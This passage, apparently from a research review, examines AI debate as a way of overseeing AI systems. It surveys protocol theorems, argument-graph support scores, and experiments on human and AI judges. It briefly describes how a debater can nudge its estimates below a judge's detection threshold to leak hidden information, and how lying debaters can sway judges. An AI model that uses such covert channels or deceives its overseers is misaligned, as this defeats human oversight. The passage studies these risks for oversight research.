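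This guarantee holds for each question separately, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only use of human judges is to ask them questions. Fragile arguments therefore take a lot of work to check under any such protocol, even when they are correct. Chen and colleagues use a special case of the same condition in a 2026 protocol with one AI system and no opponent, so the condition seems to describe the argument rather than the debate format.

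A researcher could calculate the sensitivity of an argument graph in a similar way, by treating each item as either kept or struck out. In the till graph, the result under DF-QuAD is in the clerk's favour, but striking out either (b), the three employees, or (d), the alibi, reverses it. The result under quadratic energy is against the clerk, but striking out either (a), the code record, or (c), the customer's sighting, reverses it. The sensitivity is therefore 2 under both formulas.

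### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater usually has more than one way to win, and Holland and colleagues point out that it can choose the one that also serves some other purpose. In the till case, the defence might weaken (a) either by saying that three employees knew the code or by naming them. Naming them casts suspicion on particular people, which isn't needed to reach a verdict on the clerk.

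Holland and colleagues study this in the protocol in which Alice estimates the probability of each step. Alice shifts her estimates by too little for the judge's check to detect, in a way that reveals a fact unrelated to the question. Each round reveals little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors that persist over several rounds reduces the problem but makes more work for the judge. So two debates could have equal support scores and the same correct verdict, yet leave the judge with different beliefs about other matters.

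### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has tried to formalise arguments that fall short of proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a heuristic estimator, a rule that turns informal arguments about a mathematical quantity into an estimate. The estimator would treat quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are connected.

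Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about one time in 430. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. Another argument, about divisibility by 3, then lowers it by a quarter. Each argument changes the estimate without proving anything about how many such pairs there are.

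A heuristic estimator would be a support measure for mathematics. But Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones, and AISI still lists formalising heuristic arguments as an open problem. In a debate, the presumption of independence would also put the burden of proof on the side claiming that pieces of evidence are connected. If ten customers reported the cash bag, all ten reports would count in full until the defence showed that they shared a source.

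### Applying the conditions to an ordinary debate

The prover-estimator theorems and those of Li and colleagues require a rule for combining sub-claims. Once the debaters agree on a rule, Bob can check this condition by calculating the sensitivity. But ordinary debates rarely come with such a rule. The case against the clerk could be a chain, which holds only if the clerk opened the till, took the money and carried it out in the bag, or it could be a vote among witnesses. Two judges who believe the same witnesses could therefore disagree about whether the case is well supported, because they combine the testimony differently. Choosing a formula for the argument graph means assuming a rule without showing that it is correct.

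Most real arguments also have at least one unstable step. AISI gives the example of elaborating a problem before presenting several pieces of evidence, where a mistake in the elaboration could ruin everything that follows. In the till case, someone may have miscounted the money, and if nothing is missing, the case against the clerk fails however many witnesses there are. The prover-estimator theorems assume that everyone knows where the unstable steps are, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in natural language.

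The protocol of Li and colleagues also treats the judge's final answer as the truth. Suppose the judge gets 1% of final questions wrong at random, in debates with a sensitivity limit of 4 and three rounds. An honest Alice would lose 1% of debates, and a dishonest one might lose as few as 2.5%. Over 290 debates, the honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once, so a single loss would no longer show that Alice was dishonest. Counting losses could still separate the two, but only if researchers knew the judge's error rate and the judge didn't make the same mistake every time.

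Forecasts are harder still, because a forecast has no proof before the event happens. The prover-estimator theorems cover only questions whose correct yes-or-no answer has a proof that someone could check step by step, with the help of human judgments. AISI notes that current theorems guarantee nothing for problems without a perfect answer, and suggests the weaker goal of proving that debate returns a model's genuine best guess. Researchers could still calculate how far a forecast would move if each piece of evidence were slightly weaker, but no theorem connects the result to a fallible judge's verdict.

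## Do support scores predict who wins debates between people?

Theorems cannot settle how fallible judges decide, so researchers have to look at actual verdicts. Debates between people are a good source because websites and debating societies have published thousands of them with the audience's votes. Any forecast needs a baseline. If the side in favour of the motion wins 57% of the debates in a collection, a program that always picks that side is right 57% of the time without reading the debates. The definition of winning also varies between collections, from gaining the most votes to agreeing with the most popular comment, and some definitions make the winner much easier to predict.

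### Strong topics in Oxford-style debates

The American series Intelligence Squared holds Oxford-style debates, in which two panels argue for and against a motion. It polls the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues tried to predict the winners of 118 of these debates. The side for the motion won 60 of them, so always picking that side would be right 51% of the time.

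Their program splits each transcript into topics, about 14 per debate, and labels every topic as strong or weak for each side, without using any human labels of strength. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, for example, it labelled the execution of innocent people as strong for the abolitionists. It learns from other debates how features of the language, such as pronouns, hedges and questions, relate to winning when a topic is strong and when it is weak. For a new debate, it finds the labels that would make the best case for each side, and predicts that the side whose best case scores higher will win.

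Wang and colleagues tested the program on each debate after training it on the other 117, and it picked the right winner 73.7% of the time. Accuracy was 66.1% using the same language features without topic strengths, 63.6% using counts of words and word pairs, and 58.5% using applause and laughter. Adding topic strengths therefore gave nine more correct predictions out of 118. The 73.7% came from the best-performing choice of starting labels and constraints, and other choices gave accuracies as low as 67.8%.

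The program learns topic strengths from verdicts, so they don't measure support. A topic counts as strong if it resembles topics that have won before, however good or bad the evidence is. In a more informative check, three people read the arguments on each topic in 20 debates without knowing who had won. On average, they rated 44.4% of the coherent topics as strong for the winner and 30.1% as strong for the loser. They agreed only weakly on individual topics, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Independent ratings do seem to favour winners, but an average difference doesn't show how many debates they would predict correctly.

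Judging a debate by votes gained stops a side from winning just because the audience already agreed with it, but prior opinion can still matter. A side that starts with 70% of the audience can gain at most 30 percentage points, while one that starts with 20% can gain up to 80. The opening poll might therefore help predict the winner, but Wang and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

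### Separating support from style

Youk, Malik and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Argument Strength*, analysed a much larger collection of 7,961 debates, with 42,716 judgments of how convincing the two sides were. They computed features of each side's text and found that a side was more likely to seem convincing if it cited more sources, gave fewer specific figures, used more distinct words and wrote more abstractly. Leaving out figures is not a sign of better support, though citing sources may be. Wang and colleagues found something closer to the reverse for abstract language, as strong topics in their debates went with more concrete words. Features like these may reflect a particular audience's taste.

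In a second study, Youk and colleagues tested whether moral values add anything to the text features. Arguments did better when they expressed values similar to the judge's own. A support measure cannot use this information because it has to give the same score whoever is judging. Both studies report associations, which show whether a feature is linked to a better or worse judgment but not how often it would identify the winner.

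*Large Language Model-Empowered Debate Outcome Prediction via Argument Quality Assessment* (2026) separately scores arguments from Chinese team debates on how well they justify the speaker's position (support), how well they answer the other side (response), and their style (language). Using all three scores, four standard classification methods correctly predicted the winning team 62.5% to 65.9% of the time. Accuracy was about 58% with hand-picked text features, 50.5% to 59.2% with counts of argument strategies such as analogies and examples, and 51.4% to 54.2% with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers.

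| Scores used | Average accuracy over the four methods |
|---|---|
| Support | 51.1% |
| Response | 59.8% |
| Language | 63.7% |
| Response and language | 66.0% |
| Support, response and language | 64.8% |

Support scores alone predicted the winner about as well as a coin toss, and adding them to the other two scores made the predictions slightly worse. This is the most direct evidence from debates between people against the idea that judges choose the better supported side.

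Other explanations are possible. Support is hard for language models to rate, as the Touché debates showed, so the scores may be poor. Trained teams may also prepare equally well, so that their support differs too little to decide many debates. The support score's accuracy ranged from 41% to 61% depending on the classification method, which suggests that the data are noisy. The response score also covers part of support in the wider sense, because rebuttals count towards it, and it did predict winners, though less well than style.

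### What voters believed beforehand

None of these predictors accounts for who is voting. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, a website where members debated each other and voted on other members' debates. Voters recorded their own opinion before and after each debate, and many stated their religion and politics in their profiles. Durmus and Cardie predicted which debater each voter would side with, rather than the overall winner.

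In one experiment, Durmus and Cardie selected debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as an atheist and a Christian. They kept only voters who shared one debater's outlook and had changed their opinion, then predicted which debater had changed it. On debates about religion, always picking the more common side was right 56.1% of the time. Knowing which debater shared the voter's outlook raised this to 65.4%. The best language features, personal pronouns and the positive or negative connotations of words, also reached 65.4%, and combining outlook with connotations gave 66.4%. They conclude from all their experiments that prior beliefs matter more than language, but on these debates the two predicted equally well.

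A predictor that uses only the text makes the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree. In these debates, that limits the accuracy of any such predictor, including any support measure, to 92.9%.

The experiment also shows how a prior can reveal the outcome. Everyone in the sample had changed their opinion, so a voter who began in favour of the claim must have moved away from it. A program given the voter's initial opinion could identify the persuasive debater almost every time without analysing the debate. Durmus and Cardie avoided this problem by using religion as the predictor.

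In *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (2019), Durmus and Cardie predicted the overall winner of 1,635 longer debates from the same website, each with at least five voters. The debater with more points won. Voters could give three points for more convincing arguments, two for more reliable sources, and one each for better conduct and better spelling and grammar.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
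|---|---|
| Always picking the more common winning side | 57.2% |
| Length | 58.5% |
| All language features | 60.3% |
| Similarity between debaters and voters | 62.5% |
| Debaters' share of past wins | 65.8% |
| All traits of debaters and voters | 68.4% |
| Traits and language features | 71.4% |

The language features beat length by less than two points. A debater's record of past wins did much better, although it contains nothing about the debate itself. That record may reflect popularity, or it may reflect skill at building arguments, which word counts would miss. If skill is the reason, a good support measure could capture some of it from the text. A debater's similarity to the voters is less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows who will vote until the voting is over.

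Adding language features to the traits improved prediction by about three points, so the text contains some information that the profiles do not. But those features included politeness, swear words and punctuation, so the gain is not evidence that support matters.

### When the record contains the verdict

Argument graphs seem to do far better than this on Reddit. Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation*, collected 823 threads from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each thread's verdict is the judgment in the most upvoted direct reply to the post. The researchers merged the forum's four possible verdicts into "at fault" and "not at fault".

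The central claim in each graph is that the poster is not at fault. The post supports this claim, and a language model, Mistral-7B, classifies each comment as supporting or attacking the post or comment it replies to. A gradual formula then computes the strength of the central claim, and a strength above 0.5 predicts "not at fault". Oluokun and colleagues compared four formulas, with base scores that were either higher for comments with more upvotes or the same for every argument.

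They tuned the rules on 658 threads and tested them on the other 165. The Ebs formula with the upvote rule had the best F1 score for identifying "not at fault" threads, 0.826. Always answering "not at fault" would score about 0.64, since 390 of the 823 threads have that verdict.

The most upvoted direct reply determines the verdict, and the upvote rule gives that same comment a high base score. The predictor therefore includes information about the outcome, a problem called leakage.

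DF-QuAD still reached 0.819 with fixed base scores, which do not use upvotes. The reported precision and recall imply that it classified 134 of the 165 test threads correctly, one more than Ebs did with upvotes. The program therefore did not need the upvotes, but the comments were another source of leakage. Comments on this forum often state a verdict, and a comment that says the poster did nothing wrong will normally become a support link. When every argument has the same base score, scoring the graph comes close to counting the votes of the people who choose the verdict.

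The forum's verdict is also much easier to recognise in comments than in posts. In an earlier study by Efstathiadis and colleagues, cited by Oluokun and colleagues, a language model classified posts with 62% accuracy and comments with 86%. A fairer test of the graph would delete the stated verdicts, leave out the most upvoted comment, and compare the graph with a simple count of comments on each side. Oluokun and colleagues did not report such a count. They chose not to compare the graph with a language model that reads the whole thread, because they wanted predictions that people could explain.

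The researchers chose even the fixed base score using past verdicts. They tried 100 values, and 0.24 worked best for DF-QuAD. With a base score of 0.1, the formula predicts "at fault" for an example thread in which every comment supports what it replies to. One effect of the base score is therefore to set how many supporting comments the program needs before it clears the poster.

### Graphs built from the speakers' arguments

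In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) provide the missing comparison between a graph and a language model's direct guess. They used six collections of debates and discussions and removed announcements of the result.

The method uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write an argument from each speaker's point of view in turn and mark whether it supports or attacks a claim such as "the side for the motion wins". The model then writes one supporting and one attacking reply per speaker, each aimed at one of those arguments. It scores every argument and every link, and DF-QuAD computes the final strength of the claim.

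The claim's base score comes from another model, Perplexity Decider, which reads the debate and directly estimates the probability that the claim is true. Han and colleagues call this estimate a prior, but it doesn't represent what the judge believed before the debate, because the model has already read it.

A language model's direct guess at the winner is a hard baseline for support scores to beat. Liu, Liu and He (2024) found in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 evaluated debates better than programs trained specially for the task, though both models favoured whichever response came second. A model may also guess correctly by responding to style, as the audience does, rather than to how well the arguments are supported.

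The table compares the direct guess with the full method. The percentages imply the sizes of the collections.

| Collection | Verdict to predict | Instances | Direct guess | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView (Reddit) | Did the replies change the poster's view? | 498 | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| DebateArt | Did the side for the motion win? | 94 | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| CEDAR (Chinese competitions) | Did the affirmative side win? | 489 | 66.5% | 67.9% |
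| Intelligence Squared | Did the side for the motion gain more support? | 105 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| US Supreme Court | Did the petitioner win? | 500 | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| Wikipedia deletion discussions | Did the discussion end in the stated outcome? | 500 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| All | | 2,186 | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Overall, the graph was right 31 more times than the direct guess. The Wikipedia discussions inflate the accuracy of both methods because editors usually say whether they want to keep or delete the article. This makes the outcome easy to guess, so the graph adds nothing there. Without the 500 Wikipedia instances, the graph is 72.7% accurate and the direct guess is 70.8% accurate.

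Of the 31 extra correct answers, 22 come from the Supreme Court cases. A much simpler method, asking DeepSeek five times and taking the majority answer, did better on these cases, reaching 83.6%. Removing the result from the transcripts also leaves two other possible clues to the rulings. The transcripts include the justices' own questions, which can reveal how they are leaning, and the rulings are public, so the models may have learned some of them in training.

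On the Intelligence Squared debates, the graph and the direct guess both scored 60.0%, well below the 73.7% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same series with a 2017 program. Their program had learned from other debates in the series, whereas Han and colleagues' method had no such training, and the two sets of debates are not identical. Still, using a newer and far more capable language model did not make these audiences easy to predict.

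In an Intelligence Squared debate on whether competitive sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, the side in favour won by gaining 19 percentage points. The direct guess gave that side a probability of 0.385, but the graph raised its score to 0.526, correctly predicting the win. Without two of the replies in the graph, the score would have been 0.492 and the prediction would have been wrong. Those replies were that the opponents' emotional anecdotes might not prove anything, and that they might reinforce existing opposition rather than win over undecided voters.

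The doubt about undecided voters concerns the audience and has no bearing on whether sport should accept drugs. It belongs in the graph because the central claim is that a particular side will win, and the graph is made up of reasons to expect that verdict. In the till case, the same method could count a tearful witness as an argument that the judge will find against the clerk, so the result would forecast the judge's reaction rather than measure support.

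### Predicting verdicts and finding the truth

Han and colleagues also applied argument graphs to factual claims with known answers. They tested the methods on three collections of claims, with either five or ten passages of evidence from the web. In all six tests, the method that had done best on debates was less accurate than a decision model that answered directly from the passages. On CONFACT, a collection with conflicting evidence, that method scored 69.5% with ten passages, compared with 76.3% for the decision model. DeepSeek scored 78.6% on the same claims without any evidence.

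A different kind of graph did better on facts. It gives each passage a credibility score, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. A program then computes the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable passages. DeepSeek receives all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted ones before it answers. This method had the highest score on CONFACT with ten passages, 80.3%.

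One question was whether a spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article below it explained that retching and vomiting had caused a tear. DeepSeek answered "yes" when it had only the passages. The credibility model scored the article's text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline, and DeepSeek then correctly answered "no".

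On the debates, this credibility method scored 75.4%, below both the direct guess and the other graph. The debate method was therefore better at predicting verdicts but worse at finding the truth on CONFACT. These results aren't directly comparable, because the fact-checking version of the debate method used quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, passages instead of speakers, and a different decision model. On DeepFact-Bench, another of the three collections, that version beat the credibility method when both processed every claim.

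A plausible reason for the difference is that an outcome is more likely to win a discussion if most speakers favour it, whereas several web passages can repeat the same mistake, and one reliable correction should outweigh them all. A method that counts every supporting speaker or passage in a position's favour will therefore do well on discussions and badly on the passages.

The results make the contribution of the credibility graph itself look larger than it was. With ten passages, the graph accepted all of them for 73% of claims in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. In a further test on CONFACT, DeepSeek scored 78.2% with the passages alone and 76.7% when it was also given just the list of accepted passages. The list helped only when combined with the credibility scores.

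### How much of the success belongs to the graph?

Han and colleagues also changed parts of their debate method to see how much each part contributed. The table includes ArgLLM, in which the model generates its own arguments for and against the claim. The figures cover all six collections, including Wikipedia.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 64.6% |
| Speakers' arguments, one score per argument, claim starts at 0.5 | 72.4% |
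| Speakers' arguments, separate scores for links, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.7% |
| The same graph, claim starts at DeepSeek's direct guess | 75.3% |
| The same graph, claim starts at Perplexity Decider's direct guess | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek's direct guess alone | 74.4% |
| Perplexity Decider's direct guess alone | 77.0% |

Building the graph from what the speakers said, instead of from invented arguments, raised accuracy by almost eight points, so the content of the debate clearly matters. But much of this gain may come from the number of arguments on each side. Han and colleagues also tried only counting how many of the speakers' arguments supported the claim and how many attacked it, ignoring the arguments' strengths and any replies, and this method was right 71.8% of the time.

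With a neutral starting score, the graph predicted winners about as well as DeepSeek did directly. But DeepSeek also wrote and scored the graph's arguments after reading the whole debate, so the graph is not an independent source of information and may largely restate DeepSeek's judgement. When the graph started from DeepSeek's direct prediction, it improved on that prediction by only 0.9 points.

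Some of the method's performance comes from how the DF-QuAD formula combines the information. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the finished graph with all its scores and Perplexity Decider's guess, then asked it to decide the winner. It reached 75.1%, compared with 78.4% when DF-QuAD did the calculation. Averaging the two models' direct guesses also did worse than the full method, so using two models doesn't fully explain the result.

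The graph was most useful when the direct guess was uncertain. In the roughly 1,270 instances (inferred from the reported percentages) where the guess gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. In the remaining 920 or so, it produced a net gain of 39 correct answers, or about four percentage points. The formula partly explains this difference. If the claim starts at 0.5, any surplus of attack over support reverses the prediction, but if it starts at 0.9, the surplus must exceed 0.44.

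Most of the method's success comes from the direct guess. Replacing the guess with a neutral score lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, while keeping the guess and removing the graph lowers it by 1.4. Much of that 1.4-point drop comes from the Supreme Court cases. Across the other five collections, the graph adds nine correct answers out of 1,686, too few to be confident that it helps.

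## Do judges of AI debates choose the better supported answer?

Most experiments with AI debaters use questions whose answers the researchers know, so they can count how often the judge is right. They seldom measure which answer the record better supports, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether judges choose that answer.

### What judge accuracy can and cannot show

Suppose the record favours the correct answer in a share h of debates, and the judge picks the better supported side in a share f of them, whichever side is correct. The judge is right either by following a record that favours the truth or by going against one that favours the falsehood, so

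judge accuracy = hf + (1 − h)(1 − f).

An accuracy of 70% could mean that the debate record always favours the true answer and the judge follows the record 70% of the time. It could also mean that the record favours the true answer in 70% of debates and the judge always follows it, or that the record favours the true answer in 80% of debates and the judge follows it about 83% of the time, whichever answer it favours.

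If the shares h and f are both above one half, neither can be smaller than the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 70% of the time then follows the better supported side at least 70% of the time. This holds only if the judge relies only on the record to choose an answer.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

Michael et al. and Khan et al. limited the judge's prior knowledge by asking about a text that only the debaters could read. In the first study, debates between skilled people led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. In the second, people judging debates between language models were right up to 88% of the time. Some of this success may come from debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the text.

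*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but it made little or no difference on most other tasks. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was as likely to believe it when the choice was wrong as when it was right. The judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices when an opponent argued against them.

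They also rated the debaters with the Elo system that Khan and colleagues had used. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The Elo rating system is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect than earlier studies had. Elo ratings are of limited use for predicting individual verdicts because they measure a debater's average success and don't distinguish its strong cases from its weak ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides have the same rating, so each has a predicted 50% chance of winning.

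### Critics that know more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. Neither version forced a model to defend an answer it would have rejected.

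The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
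| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. For the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate and rejected correct ones about as often.

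Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to recognise wrong solutions helped explain which pairs benefited. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better at this than a judge that saw only the solution. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, since it was larger for the last pair in the table than for the first.

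The judges also differed in how they used the critic's arguments. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts for signs that the judge had checked the claims itself, for example by working through the program. In full debates, the judges in the successful pairs did so in 91% to 100% of the reviewed cases. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. These two judges often summarised the critic's objections without testing them, and so relied on the critic's word instead of checking whether the objections were well supported.

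The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two that failed lacked both conditions. Both puzzle pairs succeeded, so the type of task may also have contributed.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. This suggests that the critic's "agree" or "disagree" may predict many of the verdicts, although the judge and critic could have similar scores and still differ on individual cases. A measure of support would have to predict verdicts better than the critic's answer alone. Including the rebuttals in that measure would help little, since removing them left 94% to 99% of these judges' verdicts unchanged. On programming tasks, researchers could measure part of the support directly by running the critic's counterexample to see whether the program fails.

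### Judges who already have an opinion

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used factual questions on which judges might start with the wrong belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it promoted exploratory research. The false statement fits the mistaken belief that such aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds.

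Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The whole study had 507 participants, but the percentages imply that only 92 judged these debates and 80 judged consultancies. Those samples are too small to show that 57.6% is better than guessing, or that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

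Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Across the debates that judges answered individually and those they went on to discuss in groups, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of verdicts from judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined several judges' answers into one vote weighted by confidence, that vote was correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Group discussion after the debate did not further improve the judges' accuracy.

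Language-model judges gained less from debate. Five commercial models already picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, probably because they had learned the facts in training. Of these, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly in accuracy, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller open models, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about the topic before judging the debates. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93.4% of the time with the correct belief and 8.1% of the time with the mistaken one. The two versions read the same debates but agreed on at most about 15% of them. A measure that ignores the judge would make the same prediction for both versions, so it could correctly predict at most about 57% of their verdicts.

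Real opinions may be easier to change than these assigned ones. The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise its view if the debate contained strong enough reasons, and it may have followed the first part more closely. Other models responded differently. With the mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

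Judges on a panel can also influence each other's verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. In panels of seven copies, minority judges gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of seven that mixed different models, minority judges gave up a wrong answer more often than a correct one (27.8% against 11.1%).

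In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated with access to reference sources, and the judge could question them. Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Across 448 consultancies, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups improved by about seven points in debate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

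The consultancies offer some evidence that judges respond to more than their own opinions. When the consultant opposed a judge's initial answer, 75% of judges who had been wrong switched to the truth, but only 51% of those who had been right switched to the falsehood. The true side may have had better evidence to cite, but the gap could also arise because judges who start out wrong are easier to persuade or are judging different claims.

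Judges' initial answers were still the best simple guide to their verdicts. Rahman and colleagues' figures for each group imply that judges changed their answer in about 26% of debates, so predicting that every judge would keep their initial answer would have been right about 74% of the time. Predicting the correct answer every time would have been right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, matched the human verdicts 67.9% of the time, and 66.1% when given the judges' demographic details and beliefs. A support measure would need to add predictive information beyond the initial answer, and a language model's own verdict is not an obvious source of it.

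### Better-rated arguments on the losing side

Unlike these studies, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) rated the arguments separately from the verdicts. It used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. These questions have no agreed answers, so the study could not measure judge accuracy. Instead, it compared what the debaters believed, how often they won and how highly another model rated their arguments.

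To measure belief, the researchers asked four models 300 questions: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer. This check shows that the remaining answers were stable, though Carro and colleagues call it a relatively weak test of belief.

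The four models debated each other on the remaining questions, and each model argued both sides. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also read each simultaneous debate with the order of the arguments reversed. The researchers calculated two Elo ratings per model, one for debates in which it defended its own belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models had higher ratings and won more consultancies when defending their beliefs.

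To rate argument quality, the researchers took three arguments a model had made for its own belief on a question and three it had made against that belief. GPT-5-chat compared them in pairs without knowing which model had written them or what that model believed. It judged which argument was more relevant to the topic, which was clearer and which used evidence better. On all three criteria, it preferred the arguments that went against the model's belief. It also found those arguments slightly more likely to attack the opponent.

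So the side whose arguments were rated higher on average lost more often. Forecasts based on these ratings alone would tend to pick the wrong winner. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people, but caution that this may not apply to AI systems.

Another possible explanation is that Haiku already favoured the side being defended. In simultaneous debates, Haiku picked the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating and whichever side each took. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku's own beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. If the debaters shared most of those beliefs, as seems likely for a question about taking bribes, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending Haiku's preferred answer too. Having each model argue both sides removes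 this advantage from comparisons between models, but not from comparisons between debates in which a model defended its belief and those in which it argued against it.

Higher-rated arguments could then lose on average, even if improving an argument helps either side. Suppose it takes an ingenious argument to defend taking the bribe and only an obvious one to oppose it. A rater may prefer the ingenious argument, and the judge may still reject the bribe. This could make β negative in the logistic regression of verdicts on S(A) − S(B) if the model leaves out which answer the judge already favours. Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing debates on the same question with the same sides, and testing whether a side wins more often when its arguments get higher ratings.

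The ratings were also a poor measure of how well supported each side's answer was. GPT-5-chat compared single arguments, some of them replies, without reading the debates they came from. Relevance and use of evidence bear on support, but clarity mostly concerns delivery, and none of the criteria covered whether a side's case was sufficient. GPT-5-chat and Haiku may also favour different kinds of argument. The study therefore shows that ratings of separate arguments can favour the losing side, but it did not test whether a rating of each side's whole case would do the same.

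### What a debater earns for the truth

Experiments that do have correct answers can ask a different question from how often the judge finds them. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, ask whether a debater does better by arguing for the truth. They run a protocol twice on each question, once with an AI system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p_F the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

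ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to judge accuracy because a protocol that provides no oversight can still produce high accuracy. In their trials on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be over 90% accurate. But this judge would believe a lie just as readily, so p_T and p_F would both be 1 and the agent score difference would be zero.

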